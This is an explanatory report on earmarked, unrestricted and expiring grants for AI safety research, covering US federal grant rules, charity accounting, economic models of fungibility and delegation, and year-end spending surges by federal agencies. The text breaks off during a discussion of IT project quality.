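# Earmarked and Unrestricted Funding for AI Safety Work, and the Effects of Budgets That Expire

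## What earmarked, unrestricted and expiring grants are

A grant is money that a government, a foundation or a private donor gives to an organisation or a person for some public benefit, without expecting repayment. Nearly every grant comes with terms, and this report is about the terms that govern what the recipient may spend the money on and by when. The recipient may spend an earmarked (or restricted) grant only on a stated purpose, usually a project with a budget. The recipient may spend an unrestricted grant, which funders often call general support, on anything within its mission, such as salaries, rent or a new line of research, or may save it for later.

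Both kinds of grant pay for work in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The choice between them probably matters more there than in older fields. AI safety is small, and outside the AI companies a few large funders, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supply much of the money, so one funder's standard terms can affect what much of the field works on. Many of the grants pay for one project over a short period, and a research plan can become outdated before the grant ends. A team with a year's funding to study a weakness in one generation of language models may find, halfway through, that the next generation doesn't have it. The team's options then depend on the terms of its grant.

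### Purpose and time

Grant-makers use "restricted" loosely to mean that a grant is limited to a purpose, has a deadline, or both. They often mean both, because a standard project grant has both limits, but a funder can impose either one without the other.

| | The recipient must spend it by a set date | No such date |
|---|---|---|
| One stated purpose | A one-year grant to build a test for deceptive behaviour in language models | A gift for research into how language models work inside, to use whenever the research needs it |
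| Anything within the mission | A five-year unrestricted grant, to use up by the end of the fifth year | An ordinary donation to a charity |

The "five years" in a five-year unrestricted grant can be a deadline for spending the money, but it can also mean that the money arrives in five instalments and the recipient may save part of each one. A grant of the second kind has no spending deadline, so it belongs in the bottom right-hand cell.

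The grant period (called the period of performance in US federal rules) is the time during which a recipient may charge costs to a grant. The unspent balance is the money left when the period or the purpose ends. A recipient that would lose this balance has a reason to spend quickly in the last weeks, and a jump in spending shortly before a budget expires is called a year-end rush.

An earmark can also restrict nothing, because money is fungible, meaning that one sum can replace another. Suppose a research group already plans to spend $300,000 of its own unrestricted money on a project, and a donor then gives it $300,000 earmarked for that project. The group can use the donor's money for the project and spend its own $300,000 elsewhere, which leaves it where an unrestricted gift would have. But if the group had thought the project worth at most $100,000, whoever paid, the earmark would make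 it spend more on the project than it would have with an unrestricted gift. A binding earmark is one that makes the recipient spend differently from how it would have spent the same sum unrestricted.

Money can be unrestricted at one step and earmarked at the next. In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and fund managers allocate the money within a broad remit, so the donors set few conditions, but a researcher may still receive a grant for a tightly defined project. Block funding is recurring money for an institution, such as a university, which divides it internally and decides how strictly to restrict its use.

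### The life of a $300,000 grant

In an invented example, a small nonprofit research group asks for $300,000 to spend 12 months building a test of whether language models behave better when they can tell that someone is evaluating them. In the earmarked version, a US federal agency funds the work under Title 2, Part 200 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200, or the "Uniform Guidance"). The example uses federal rules because they are public and detailed enough to follow step by step. Private foundations write their own terms, which can be much looser. In the unrestricted version, a private donor gives the same sum as general support, with no end date.

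For the earmarked version, the group writes a project plan and a budget of $190,000 for salaries, $60,000 for computing, $15,000 to bring outside participants to a workshop and $35,000 for overheads. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a budget as the financial plan that the agency approves, so the group must then account to the agency for any departures from it. *Revision of budget and program plans*, in the government's online edition of the Code (eCFR), normally lets research groups start spending up to 90 days before the award date. They do so at their own risk, since the agency need not repay them if the award falls through. The unrestricted donor looks at the group more than the project, and may well read the plan but doesn't approve one.

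The federal agency pays out the $300,000 in stages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR 200 Subpart D* (2025) limits advance payments to the minimum the group needs for its immediate cash requirements, so it might draw about $25,000 a month. If the group's financial systems are not up to standard, the agency will usually reimburse it instead. The group then pays first and submits a claim, which the agency has 30 days to pay. This can be the hardest term in the agreement for a small group with no savings, but the rules allow a start-up advance for recipients without enough working capital. The group doesn't need a separate bank account, but its books must track the award separately, and it must return any interest above $500 a year. The private donor can send everything at once, and the group keeps the interest.

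By month four, computing has cost less than planned, and the group wants to move $33,000 from computing to salaries. Under the earmarked grant, the agency may restrict transfers between cost categories only when the federal share of the award is above the simplified acquisition threshold and the transfers exceed 10% of the total budget. The $33,000 is 11% of the budget, but OpenGrants' *Managing the Award*, a guide for grant recipients, gives the threshold as $350,000, so the limit doesn't apply to a $300,000 award. However, moving even $1,000 of the workshop money to another line requires written approval, whatever the size of the award. Under the unrestricted grant, the only budget lines are those the group sets for itself.

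In month five a new generation of models comes out, and the group decides that its original question is no longer worth the remaining money. It wants to study a different one with the same staff and computers. The group needs the agency's prior written approval to change the project's scope or objective, even if the budget stays the same. The agency should answer within 30 days or say in writing when it will, and it can refuse. The earmark also restricts who does the work. The group would need approval to replace anyone the award names as key personnel, or if the lead researcher stepped away for more than three months or cut their time on the project by a quarter. With unrestricted money, the director could change the topic the same afternoon and mention it in the next letter to the donor, but a charity set up for AI safety research would still have to spend the money on that mission.

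The change of plan delays the work, and by month 11 the group still has money but too little time to finish. It needs a no-cost extension, which is a later end date with no additional money. Research awards by default let the recipient take one such extension, of up to 12 months, without asking for approval. Under the eCFR's *Modifications to Period of Performance*, the recipient must notify the agency in writing, with reasons, at least 10 days before the grant period ends, and the new date then becomes part of the award. The recipient may not take this extension solely to use up unspent funds; there has to be unfinished work. A second extension, or one that changes the scope of the work, needs the agency's approval.

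Agencies can take the convenience away. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, announced in *NOT-OD-25-110* (2025) that it had temporarily disabled its online function for extensions and that every request would need prior approval. It said staff had to check whether the work proposed for the extra months fitted the agency's mission and priorities. A recipient who wanted only more time therefore had to justify the project again. The unrestricted version of the invented grant has no end date. If the donor had set one, the group would also have had to ask for more time, but it would not have had to justify a particular project.

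A related permission, carryover, lets a group spend one budget period's unspent money in the next. It is irrelevant to a one-year grant with a single budget period, but on a three-year award with annual budgets it determines whether the group can keep money left over from a slow first year. Research awards allow carryover by default unless the agency's terms differ, as some do. For example, Washington University in St. Louis warns its staff in its *Federal Closeout Guidelines* that they cannot carry forward balances on NIH's F31 and F32 fellowships.

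Once the grant period ends, the group has 120 days to submit its final reports, pay its outstanding bills and return any uncommitted money it isn't authorized to keep. A recipient that fails to do this risks a formal finding of non-compliance in SAM.gov, the government's register of contractors and grantees, according to *Closeout & Post-Closeout Responsibilities*, guidance from the Economic Development Administration, a federal grant-maker. The group must keep its records for three years after the final financial report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grant Closeout*, closeout also includes a decision about any property the group bought with the money and the agency's review of everything the group submits. The private donor may want a few pages on how the year went, or nothing.

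Suppose the group has $40,000 left, of which it owes $15,000 for computing in the final month. Under the federal grant, it can still pay that bill during the 120 days because it took on the obligation within the grant period. The other $25,000 goes back to the agency, or more likely never left it, since the group drew cash only as it needed it. A private foundation that earmarked its grant might let the group keep the $25,000 or move it to a follow-up project, or might ask for it back, depending on the agreement. With an unrestricted grant, the group pays the bill and puts the $25,000 into its reserves. This is the only one of the three grants under which the group can count in advance on keeping its savings.

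Returning an unspent balance is different from a clawback, which is a legal demand that a recipient give back money already paid, whether or not the recipient has spent it. Federal agencies can claw back grant money even after closeout. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-closeout adjustments and continuing responsibilities* (2019, since renumbered) lets an agency disallow costs after a later audit and recover the money, provided that it notifies the recipient within the record-keeping period. An unrestricted grant gives an auditor much less to disallow, but if a donor goes bankrupt, the people winding up its estate can sometimes sue for the return of gifts, whatever the terms were.

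### How accounts and law treat restricted money

US nonprofits show donor restrictions on the balance sheet itself. Under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's *ASU 2016-14* (2016), they report net assets (what they own minus what they owe) in two classes, those with donor restrictions and those without. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the standard reduced three classes to two by merging "temporarily restricted" and "permanently restricted" net assets. American Nonprofits' *ASU 2016-14 Are You Ready?* defines net assets without donor restrictions as those available for general operations. A research group with $900,000 in net assets, $850,000 of it earmarked for projects, has $50,000 to cover a broken lease or a researcher's salary between grants. Money the group's own board sets aside for next year is not donor-restricted, because the board can change its mind.

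The notes to a nonprofit's accounts still list time, purpose and perpetual restrictions separately, according to *New Financial Reporting Standards for Nonprofits*, by the accounting firm KLR. A time restriction typically means that the nonprofit can't use the money until some date, as with next year's instalment of a grant. This is nearly the opposite of a deadline for spending it. Readers of the accounts can therefore see how much of the nonprofit's money is restricted but may have little idea how much of it will expire.

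In England and Wales, trust law backs restrictions on charitable money. The *Syria Aid* inquiry by the Charity Commission, the charity regulator there, explains that people who appeal for money for stated charitable aims hold it on trust for those aims. The regulator's *Restitution and recovery of charitable funds* sets out what the Commission can do when trustees lose or misapply money. The current accounting rules for UK charities, the Charities SORP-Making Body's *Charities SORP 2026* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The draft version, *Exposure Draft SORP 2026*, sorted charitable funds into unrestricted funds, restricted funds and endowments.

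If a UK project ends with restricted money unspent, the charity should ask the donor what to do with it. Most donors will extend the period, broaden the purpose or accept partial spending, according to *Restricted vs unrestricted funds explained*, an unofficial online guide for trustees. Spending the remainder on something else without permission is a breach. These rules apply only if the donations were restricted. The Carey family raised money for Anaphylaxis UK believing the charity would ring-fence it, but later learned that it had gone to general purposes because nobody had restricted the donations. The Fundraising Regulator found the charity in breach for failing to give the family proper information and support, according to Mondaq's *Fundraising Regulator issues investigation report*.

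US federal agencies apply 2 CFR 200 through their own terms. NIH's are in the *NIH Grants Policy Statement*, which sets the standard terms and conditions for all its grants. NIH published the current revision in March 2026 (NIH, 2026) and confirmed in a further notice in April that it had incorporated the government-wide changes of 2024 (NIH, 2026).

On 29 May 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed a rewrite of 2 CFR 200, which the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) summarises. The termination provision is probably the most important part for anyone planning research. It would let an agency end an award when that was in the agency's own interest, as the National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026)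 explains. Recipients could then rely much less on the end date in a grant agreement, because the money could stop before it.

Congress has delayed the rewrite through a stopgap spending law of September 2026, which bars OMB from finalising it through 11 December, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). In November, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that the National Science Foundation and other agencies were introducing similar terms on their own, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). By early December, OMB was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). It was still unclear whether that stopgap would also extend the bar on the new grant rules.

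## Models of when an earmark changes spending and what flexibility is worth

Whether an earmark binds depends on how large it is beside the recipient's unrestricted money, and on how much the recipient wanted to spend on that purpose anyway. Take an organisation that can move its own money freely between projects. On any purpose A it will spend whichever is larger: the sum that donors have earmarked for A, or the amount it would choose to spend on A out of its whole budget, earmarked and unrestricted money together. If it has U dollars unrestricted and R dollars earmarked for A, and wants to put a share s of everything into A, then

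spending on A = the larger of R and s × (U + R).

Suppose a lab has $2.0 million of unrestricted money and wants to spend 40% of its budget on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. It therefore spends $0.8 million on interpretability. A donor then gives $0.5 million earmarked for interpretability, which raises the budget to $2.5 million. The lab now wants to spend 40% of that, or $1.0 million, on interpretability, so its spending there rises by only $0.2 million. It uses the donor's $0.5 million for interpretability and moves $0.3 million of its own money to other things. An unrestricted $0.5 million would have had the same effect.

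If the sums are swapped, the lab has $0.5 million unrestricted and $2.0 million earmarked for interpretability. It would still like to spend $1.0 million on interpretability, but the earmark binds because it requires the lab to spend $2.0 million.

| Unrestricted | Earmarked for interpretability | What the lab would choose to spend on it | What it spends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0M | none | $0.8M | $0.8M |
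| $2.0M | $0.5M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| $2.0M | $1.0M | $1.2M | $1.2M |
| $2.0M | $2.0M | $1.6M | $2.0M |
| $0.5M | $2.0M | $1.0M | $2.0M |

The earmark binds when R is greater than U × s/(1 − s). For this lab, the threshold is two thirds of its unrestricted money, or about $1.33 million if it has $2.0 million. R is the total from all donors, so once other donors' earmarks exceed the threshold, even a small earmarked gift adds its full value to interpretability. Unrestricted gifts then add nothing to interpretability. In the last row of the table, the lab's unrestricted money could grow from $0.5 million to $3.0 million before any of it went to interpretability.

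GiveWell's *“Room for more funding” continued* (2009) gives nearly the same rule. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, reasoned that a restricted gift only crowds out unrestricted money unless it is larger than the unrestricted money the programme already gets. For the lab, that threshold would be $0.8 million. It is lower than $1.33 million because GiveWell was asking when a gift forces a programme's budget above its old level. A $1.0 million earmark does that, but with $3.0 million in total the lab would choose to spend $1.2 million on interpretability anyway.

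GiveWell's example was Smile Train, a charity that funds doctors in developing countries to repair cleft lips and palates. GiveWell believed the charity already had more money for this surgery than suitable doctors to spend it on, so a gift restricted to the surgery would in effect fund its other activities. After looking at the accounts of several large international charities, GiveWell found that most had plenty of unrestricted money they could move between activities, and guessed that restrictions rarely had a real effect. It advised donors to find an organisation whose priorities they could accept and give without restrictions. A small research group that lives on project grants has much less money it can move, so GiveWell's guess may not apply to it.

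In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that charities undo their donors' choices so thoroughly. He thought perhaps half of them would spend more on whichever programme attracted more earmarked money, even when they could have cancelled the effect, though he said he had no first-hand knowledge. Another commenter replied that charities have no reason to do this, since they need to spend only enough on a popular programme to advertise it.

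### When money sticks

Ord's doubt has some support from research on governments. In theory, a US state that receives an unconditional federal grant should treat it like a rise in local incomes, spending a little of it and returning the rest to residents through lower taxes. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) puts the predicted rise in spending at roughly 5–10% of the grant for most states, but many studies had found far larger rises, some near 100%. The economist Arthur Okun named this the flypaper effect because the money seems to stick where it hits.

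Inman's later review, also titled *The Flypaper Effect* (2008), reports that an extra dollar of residents' income raises local government spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grant raises it by 30 cents to a full dollar. Some of this gap could be measurement error, because researchers may have mistaken matching grants, which make each extra unit of a service cheaper, for lump sums. Places that value a service most may also win the most money for it. When Brian Knight allowed for this in a study of highway grants, he found that each grant dollar raised highway spending by much less than the full dollar that the simple estimate gave. The same problem would affect any study of earmarked research grants, because donors tend to give interpretability money to groups that already want to do interpretability.

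Inman also describes four studies of grants that changed for reasons outside the recipient's control. In one, US school districts spent all of an increase in federal education aid in the first year, but within three years they had passed most of it back to residents as lower local taxes. The effect on spending lasted in the other three studies, two of US states and one of Swedish municipalities. Inman prefers a political explanation, that voters can't fully control what their representatives do with a grant.

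Most of these grants had no earmark, so they test only the assumption behind the binding rule, that the recipient treats all its money as one pot. The closest case to an earmark is the money that US states received from a settlement with the tobacco industry. Inman treats this money as a lump sum, but states spent about 20 cents of each dollar on tobacco control, whereas an extra dollar of residents' income would have added almost nothing to that spending. The source of the money apparently influenced how states used it, even without a binding restriction. A research group might also spend more of an interpretability gift on interpretability than the rule implies, out of respect for the donor or because nobody revised the budget.

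This kind of inertia can arise without politics. In *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2009) studied a company retirement plan in which employees at first chose how to invest their own contributions, while the firm chose the investments for the money it added. Employees ignored the firm's choice when making their own. Once they had to make both choices together, they treated the two as a single portfolio. By analogy, a lab whose research director sets every budget line at the same meeting will probably offset an earmark more fully than a lab in which each team has its own budget.

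Foreign aid gives a more direct test, since donors do tie it to purposes. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) uses data on 14 developing countries from 1971 to 1990 to compare how a sector's public spending changes with an extra dollar of cheap loans earmarked for that sector and with an extra dollar of general government money. If the effects are equal, the government is treating the loan as general money and the earmark does nothing. If the loan raises the sector's spending by a full dollar, the earmark works completely.

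For transport and communication, each dollar of loans was associated with 92 cents more spending in the sector, compared with 10 cents for each dollar of general money. For agriculture, the loans had no measurable effect on the sector's spending. Energy was in between, with governments using about two thirds of the loan money as if it were general money. The paper's summary also lists education among the sectors from which governments diverted loans, but only some of the estimates support this. There was no sign that the diverted money went to the military.

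Feyzioglu and colleagues were unsure why transport was different. One possible reason is that donors often required governments to put their own money into the same transport projects, which makes withdrawal harder. Another is that a government can't easily build a slightly smaller share of a bridge. The loan figures leave out grants, which could bias the results. Donors also spend some aid directly in a country, bypassing its government's budget. A researcher who counts this money as aid but can't find it in public spending may wrongly conclude that the government diverted it. *Is foreign aid fungible?*, a study of aid to education and health, argues that mixing this aid with aid that goes through the budget biases the estimates.

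A donor could try to make even a small earmark bind by requiring the recipient to maintain its own spending. The lab in the example would have to keep spending $0.8 million of its own money on interpretability and add the donor's $0.5 million, for a total of $1.3 million instead of $1.0 million. Feyzioglu and colleagues considered such conditions hard to enforce on governments, because their revenues vary from year to year and they often have several donors that don't coordinate. The conditions would be no easier to enforce on a young research group whose budget doubles in a year.

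### Displacement between donors

Even an earmark that binds inside one organisation can fail to change what a field does, because other donors react to it. Suppose the $2.0 million donor makes the lab do twice as much interpretability as it wants. If a second funder was about to pay for the same work at a university and now sees no need to, total interpretability research may hardly change. In effect, the first donor has paid for whatever the second funder does with its money instead.

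GiveWell's *The fungibility question* shows how an evaluator can quantify this. For a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine during the high-risk season, GiveWell estimated the chance that one of the two largest global malaria funders would pay if it didn't. The chance was 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell also assumed that money it displaced from one of those funders, the Global Fund, would do about 14% as much good in its next use. If that figure held for both funders, and no one else would step in, a dollar in Sokoto would achieve about 83% of what it would if GiveWell were the only possible donor (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.14), and a dollar in Togo about 44%. GiveWell rated the programme about 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, so displacement could account for much, but not all, of the gap.

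When a reader asked where these probabilities came from, GiveWell staff called them subjective guesses. Another reader pointed out that a funder devoted to malaria would probably spend displaced money on something nearly as good, which would make displacement matter much less. Donors can also draw in support from others, as when a drug company donates pills because a donor has funded their delivery.

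### Control and initiative

So far, the funder has wanted an earmark to bind because the recipient's aims differ from its own. The aims may differ from the start, or they may diverge through mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from the work its donors wanted to support. An earmark that has no effect today can protect against later drift. The $0.5 million earmark in the first example has no effect while the lab wants to spend 40% of its $2.5 million on interpretability, but it would bind if that share fell below 20%.

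Another reason is that a funder usually can't see how hard a group is working or where every dollar ends up. Inman mentions an extreme case from Uganda, where only 15 cents of each dollar of central government aid to schools initially reached them, because district officials kept the rest for their own use. After the government publicised the sums and gave village councils the power to monitor them, the schools received 85 cents. The money already had a stated purpose, but no one had been in a position to check that it reached the schools.

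Checking for theft is different from vetting ideas, though, and closer supervision can make people put less effort into finding good ideas. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this for bosses and subordinates, and the model also fits funders and research groups fairly well. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A funder that can approve or reject projects but doesn't know which is best will approve whatever the group proposes, so the group has the real authority.

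In the model, the funder and the group can each put effort into finding out which of several projects are good. When the funder has the right to decide, it picks its own favourite if it is well informed and accepts the group's favourite if only the group is informed. The group therefore has less reason to investigate when the funder may overrule it. Giving the group the right to decide increases its effort, but the funder loses control over which project is chosen.

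Whether a funder gains by giving up control can depend on how much it values the group's favourite project, as an invented example shows. Suppose the funder finds out which project is best half the time. The group finds a good project half the time if the funder can overrule it and 90% of the time if the funder can't. The funder's favourite is worth 1 to the funder, and the group's favourite is worth 0.9. Keeping control gives the funder 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Letting the group decide gives the funder 0.9 × 0.9 from when the group is informed, plus 0.1 × 0.5 from when only the funder is, or 0.86. If the group's favourite were worth only 0.5 to the funder, keeping control would give about 0.63 and letting the group decide would give 0.50. The funder does equally well either way when the group's favourite is worth about 0.69.

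Whether to earmark therefore depends mainly on how closely the funder and the group agree and how much the group's initiative matters. Aghion and Tirole concluded that a boss should delegate a decision if it matters relatively little to her and a lot to the subordinate, if she can trust the subordinate's choice, or if the decision is so new that she has no expertise in it. Research on unfamiliar AI systems often meets the last condition. A funder has a better case for an earmark when it has worked on a problem for years and knows which experiment it wants.

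They also found that a subordinate with very different aims may keep information from a boss who has the right to decide, for fear that she will use it to overrule him. So a group under a strict earmark might delay telling its funder that the project is going badly. A boss with too many subordinates can't look closely at any of them, so she accepts most of what they propose. A grant officer with 60 project grants may have the right to approve every change of scope but very little real control. This could even be good for the research, since the groups know she will rarely interfere.

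The boss can choose an arrangement between full control and full freedom. She can let work begin without approval but keep the power to stop it later. Stopping it has some downside for her, so she will do it only when the stakes are high. She can also rule out particular projects. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole discuss a case in which freedom makes the subordinate search less for a better project, because he already knows of one that he would enjoy and that would harm the boss. Their main remedy is to exclude that project in advance. A funder could similarly offer a grant for any AI safety work except work that mainly makes AI systems more capable.

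### Paying people to try things that may fail

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who has two periods and must choose between a familiar method, with a known chance of success, and a new one that will probably do worse at first but might turn out to be better. In an example with invented numbers, the familiar method succeeds half the time, so it averages one success over the two periods. The new method is equally likely to be a poor one that succeeds 10% of the time or a good one that succeeds 80% of the time, so its chance of success in the first period is 45%.

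If the new method succeeds, it is probably the good version, and its chance of succeeding again rises to about 72%. If it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method. This plan yields about 1.05 successes on average, slightly more than using the familiar method throughout. But a worker who had to keep using the new method even after a failure would average only 0.90 successes, and would be right not to try it. An earmark that forbids a change of method can therefore deter people from a risky project that would otherwise be worth trying.

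The employer in Manso's model can see whether the worker succeeds but not which method they use. Rewarding early success pushes workers towards the familiar method, because it is more likely to succeed early. The best contract for encouraging exploration therefore pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success in the second, so a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the employer may do best to pay for an early failure, as a sign that the worker tried something new.

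Manso proved that a series of short contracts can't reproduce the best long contract for exploration. Sometimes short contracts can't encourage exploration at all, because an employer who can't commit to second-period terms can only reward first-period work based on first-period results. This result concerns the length of the commitment and doesn't involve restrictions on purpose. A one-year unrestricted grant, renewable if the first year goes well, could therefore make researchers more cautious than a five-year project grant.

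Threatening to end the contract after an early failure discourages laziness, which Manso's model also allows for, but it makes the familiar method more attractive. Whether a funder should use the threat depends on whether laziness or sticking to the familiar method is the greater danger. Honest early feedback helps in either case, because people need to know that an idea is failing before they can abandon it.

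Ederer and Manso tested the scheme in a laboratory and found that people explored more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded late success. Manso also helped test the idea on working biomedical scientists. The theory is about pay, but researchers on a grant usually care about reputation and the next grant as well. Manso acknowledges that the model allows only success or failure in each period, and that the best contract might reward a spectacular early success if a new method could produce one.

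Unrestricted money may give freedom to someone other than the researcher. Manso cites evidence from Amit Seru that managers in conglomerates avoid novel projects when headquarters can move their money elsewhere. A general grant to a large institute can leave its researchers in the same position, whereas an earmark for their project would protect their money from their own director. Bank of America tried to provide such protection with a central fund for experiments in 25 of its branches. It set the team a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the experiments failed in the first year, apparently because the team feared that the rest of the bank wouldn't accept too many failures.

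### What a movable budget is worth

The freedom to move money between projects can raise a grant's average return. Suppose project A will return either 1 or 3 units of value per dollar, with equal chance, and project B will return 2. A group starts on A and learns halfway through the grant which return A will give. If the funder has tied the whole budget to A, the average return is 2 per dollar. If the group can move the money, the first half still returns an average of 2, but the group then stays with A if it returns 3 and switches to B if it returns 1. The second half therefore returns an average of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, which raises the average for the whole grant to 2.25.

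The 12.5% advantage depends on how uncertain A's return is and how early the news comes. If A could return either 0 or 4, the movable budget would return 2.5 per dollar. If A could return only 1.9 or 2.1, the movable budget would return 2.025, and the funder would lose almost nothing by insisting on A. With A's original possible returns, getting the news earlier, a quarter of the way through, would raise the movable budget's return to about 2.38.

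An earmark also does less harm if the funder readily approves changes. Suppose the grant lasts a year and the group loses one month of work while it waits for permission to switch to B. The average return is then about 2.17, which keeps two thirds of the advantage. A good part of the case for unrestricted money is therefore that it avoids slow or unpredictable approval, at least for a group with only one alternative project in mind.

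The advantage of flexibility shrinks when a free group spends money on things the funder doesn't value. If this wastes 20% of the second half's value to the funder, the second half returns 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 and the advantage disappears. If the waste runs through the entire grant, about 11% is enough to cancel it. The calculation doesn't show whether a particular funder's grantees waste 2% or 30%, or how often their first plan turns out to be wrong. It also counts as waste anything the funder doesn't value, including work that later turns out to be important, and it assumes that the group recognises a bad project and is willing to drop it.

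A deadline can remove the advantage even when the money has no stated purpose. If the grant expires before the news about A arrives, the group has to spend everything without knowing, and gets 2.0. With no deadline, it could save the whole grant until the news arrived and get 2.5, provided the news would come whether or not the group worked on A. The 2.5 is too high in practice, because a lab can't send its researchers home for six months and expect them to come back. But a group with some savings can postpone the spending that can wait, such as a large computing bill. A group whose money is about to expire can't, and economists have a separate model of how it spends what is left.

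## Spending before a budget expires: the model and the government data

That model comes from research on purchasing by US federal agencies, which usually have to commit their money by 30 September or lose it. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) starts with an agency that doesn't know in the autumn what it will need the following summer. A flu outbreak or a jump in prices could make a dollar much more useful later, so the agency sensibly saves some of its budget. If the need never comes, the agency spends the savings wastefully, on whatever it can buy before they expire.

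### A reserve that expires

Suppose a research team with a one-year grant holds back $200,000. There is an even chance that it will need the money for urgent work worth 2 units of value per dollar, such as testing an important new AI model. If not, the team rushes to spend the money in the last few weeks of the grant, on work worth 0.6 per dollar. The reserve is worth 1.3 per dollar on average (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6), so the team is right to keep it if the routine work it gives up is worth less.

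If the grant allowed carryover, the team could save the unneeded money for work worth 1.2 per dollar next year. The expected gain would be 0.5 × 200,000 × (1.2 − 0.6), or 60,000 units of value. If the team instead returned the money to a funder with uses worth 1.5 per dollar, the expected gain would be 90,000 units. But the extra value would come from other people's projects, while the team's own work gets 0.6 per dollar from rushed spending and nothing from returned money.

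Expiry can also do harm without causing a year-end rush. Suppose the routine work is worth 1.4 per dollar. Since an expiring reserve is worth only 1.3, the team spends everything early and has nothing left if the urgent work turns up. With carryover, the reserve would be worth 1.6 (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.2), so the team would keep it and be better off by 40,000 units on average. An auditor checking for hurried year-end purchases would miss this loss.

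Liebman and Mahoney divide the year into two halves. The agency has a budget B. It learns α₁, which measures how valuable spending is in the first half, but doesn't yet know α₂, the same measure for the second. It then chooses its spending in each half, x₁ and x₂, to maximise

α₁v(x₁) + the expected value of α₂v(x₂), where x₁ + x₂ can't exceed B.

The function v rises with spending at a decreasing rate, either because the agency funds its best projects first or because a fixed staff has less time for each contract as the number of contracts grows. For example, suppose v is the logarithm, B is $1.2 million, and each α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The agency then spends $400,000 in the first half if α₁ is 0.5 and $720,000 if α₁ is 1.5. On average, it spends $560,000 in the first half and has $640,000 left for the second.

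Liebman and Mahoney proved that, for several common forms of v, the agency spends more on average in the second half and gets less value per dollar from it. They call spending wasteful when the last dollar is worth less than it costs society to provide. Some waste is inevitable because the agency spends everything it has left even when α₂ turns out to be low.

### Why recipients don't give the money back

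In the model, this happens only because unspent money is worth nothing to the agency. Many recipients also fear that a funder will take an unspent balance as a sign that they need less, and will cut their next budget. Suppose the team in the example believes that returning $200,000 brings a 25% chance of losing $200,000 from next year's grant, which it would have spent on work worth 1.2 per dollar. The expected loss is 60,000 units of value, so the team would do better to spend the money on something useless than to return it.

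Critics of federal spending often give this fear as the main cause of the year-end rush. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation does so in *Use It Or Lose It Spending Surge Evident in Race to Award* (2019), and Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, describe officials who worry that Congress will treat unused funds as unneeded. Eichenauer (2016), in *December fever in public finance*, agreed that the fear was widespread among officials but said there was no evidence that it was justified. She also pointed out that the fear explains why agencies spend their whole budget but not why they first hold money back, since they could spend it all evenly through the year.

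### What agencies buy in the last week

To look for the jump in spending, Liebman and Mahoney used records of nearly all federal contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2009, covering 14.6 million purchases worth $2.6 trillion. Purchasing was only about 15% of federal spending, but agencies have the most control over its timing. If spending were even, each week would account for 1.9% of the year's total. The last week accounted for 8.7%, 4.9 times the average of the other weeks. Spending jumped at every major agency, though the last week's share ranged from 3.6% at the Department of Transportation to 20.4% at the State Department. The jump was still there a decade later. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation estimated that contract awards in the last month of fiscal 2019 were nearly 75% above the monthly average.

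A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a phone call at 9 p.m. every 30 September. The fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, and the caller wanted to know whether he could use any money in his remaining three hours. The contract records fit his account. On the last day of the year, contracts under $100,000, which need less oversight, made up a 75% larger share of annual spending in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern. Larger contracts showed no such difference.

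The size of the jump depended heavily on what agencies were buying:

| Type of purchase | Share of the year's spending in the last week |
|---|---|
| Construction of buildings and facilities | 28.6% |
| Furniture | 18.4% |
| Computing equipment | 14.9% |
| Research and development | 5.3% |
| Medical services | 1.7% |
| Fuels and lubricants | 0.7% |
| All contracts | 8.7% |

Federal law is one reason for these differences. An agency may use a year's money only for that year's genuine needs, so it can't order next year's gasoline in late September. But it can decide that a roof needs repair or that its computers need replacing.

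An agency that doesn't know its budget has good reason to delay spending, and Congress didn't finish its annual spending bills on time in any year from 2000 to 2009. Liebman and Mahoney estimated that a ten-week delay, roughly the average, adds about one percentage point to the last week's share of the year's spending, so this can account for only a small part of the jump. Governments may also wait to see how much tax comes in. *Do governments go Christmas shopping*, from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, reports that Estonia's spending on schools and health care is no different in December, but that the government tends to delay investment and military spending until revenues are more certain.

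### Whether the late projects are worse

An agency can plan for spare money months ahead, so a late purchase may still be a good one. To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used the IT Dashboard, a government website that rated the progress of major information technology projects. Their sample had 686 projects with a combined planned cost of $130 billion. Each project had a score from 0 to 10, which averaged ratings for cost performance, punctuality and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. If the officer's rating was lower than the average, it replaced the average.

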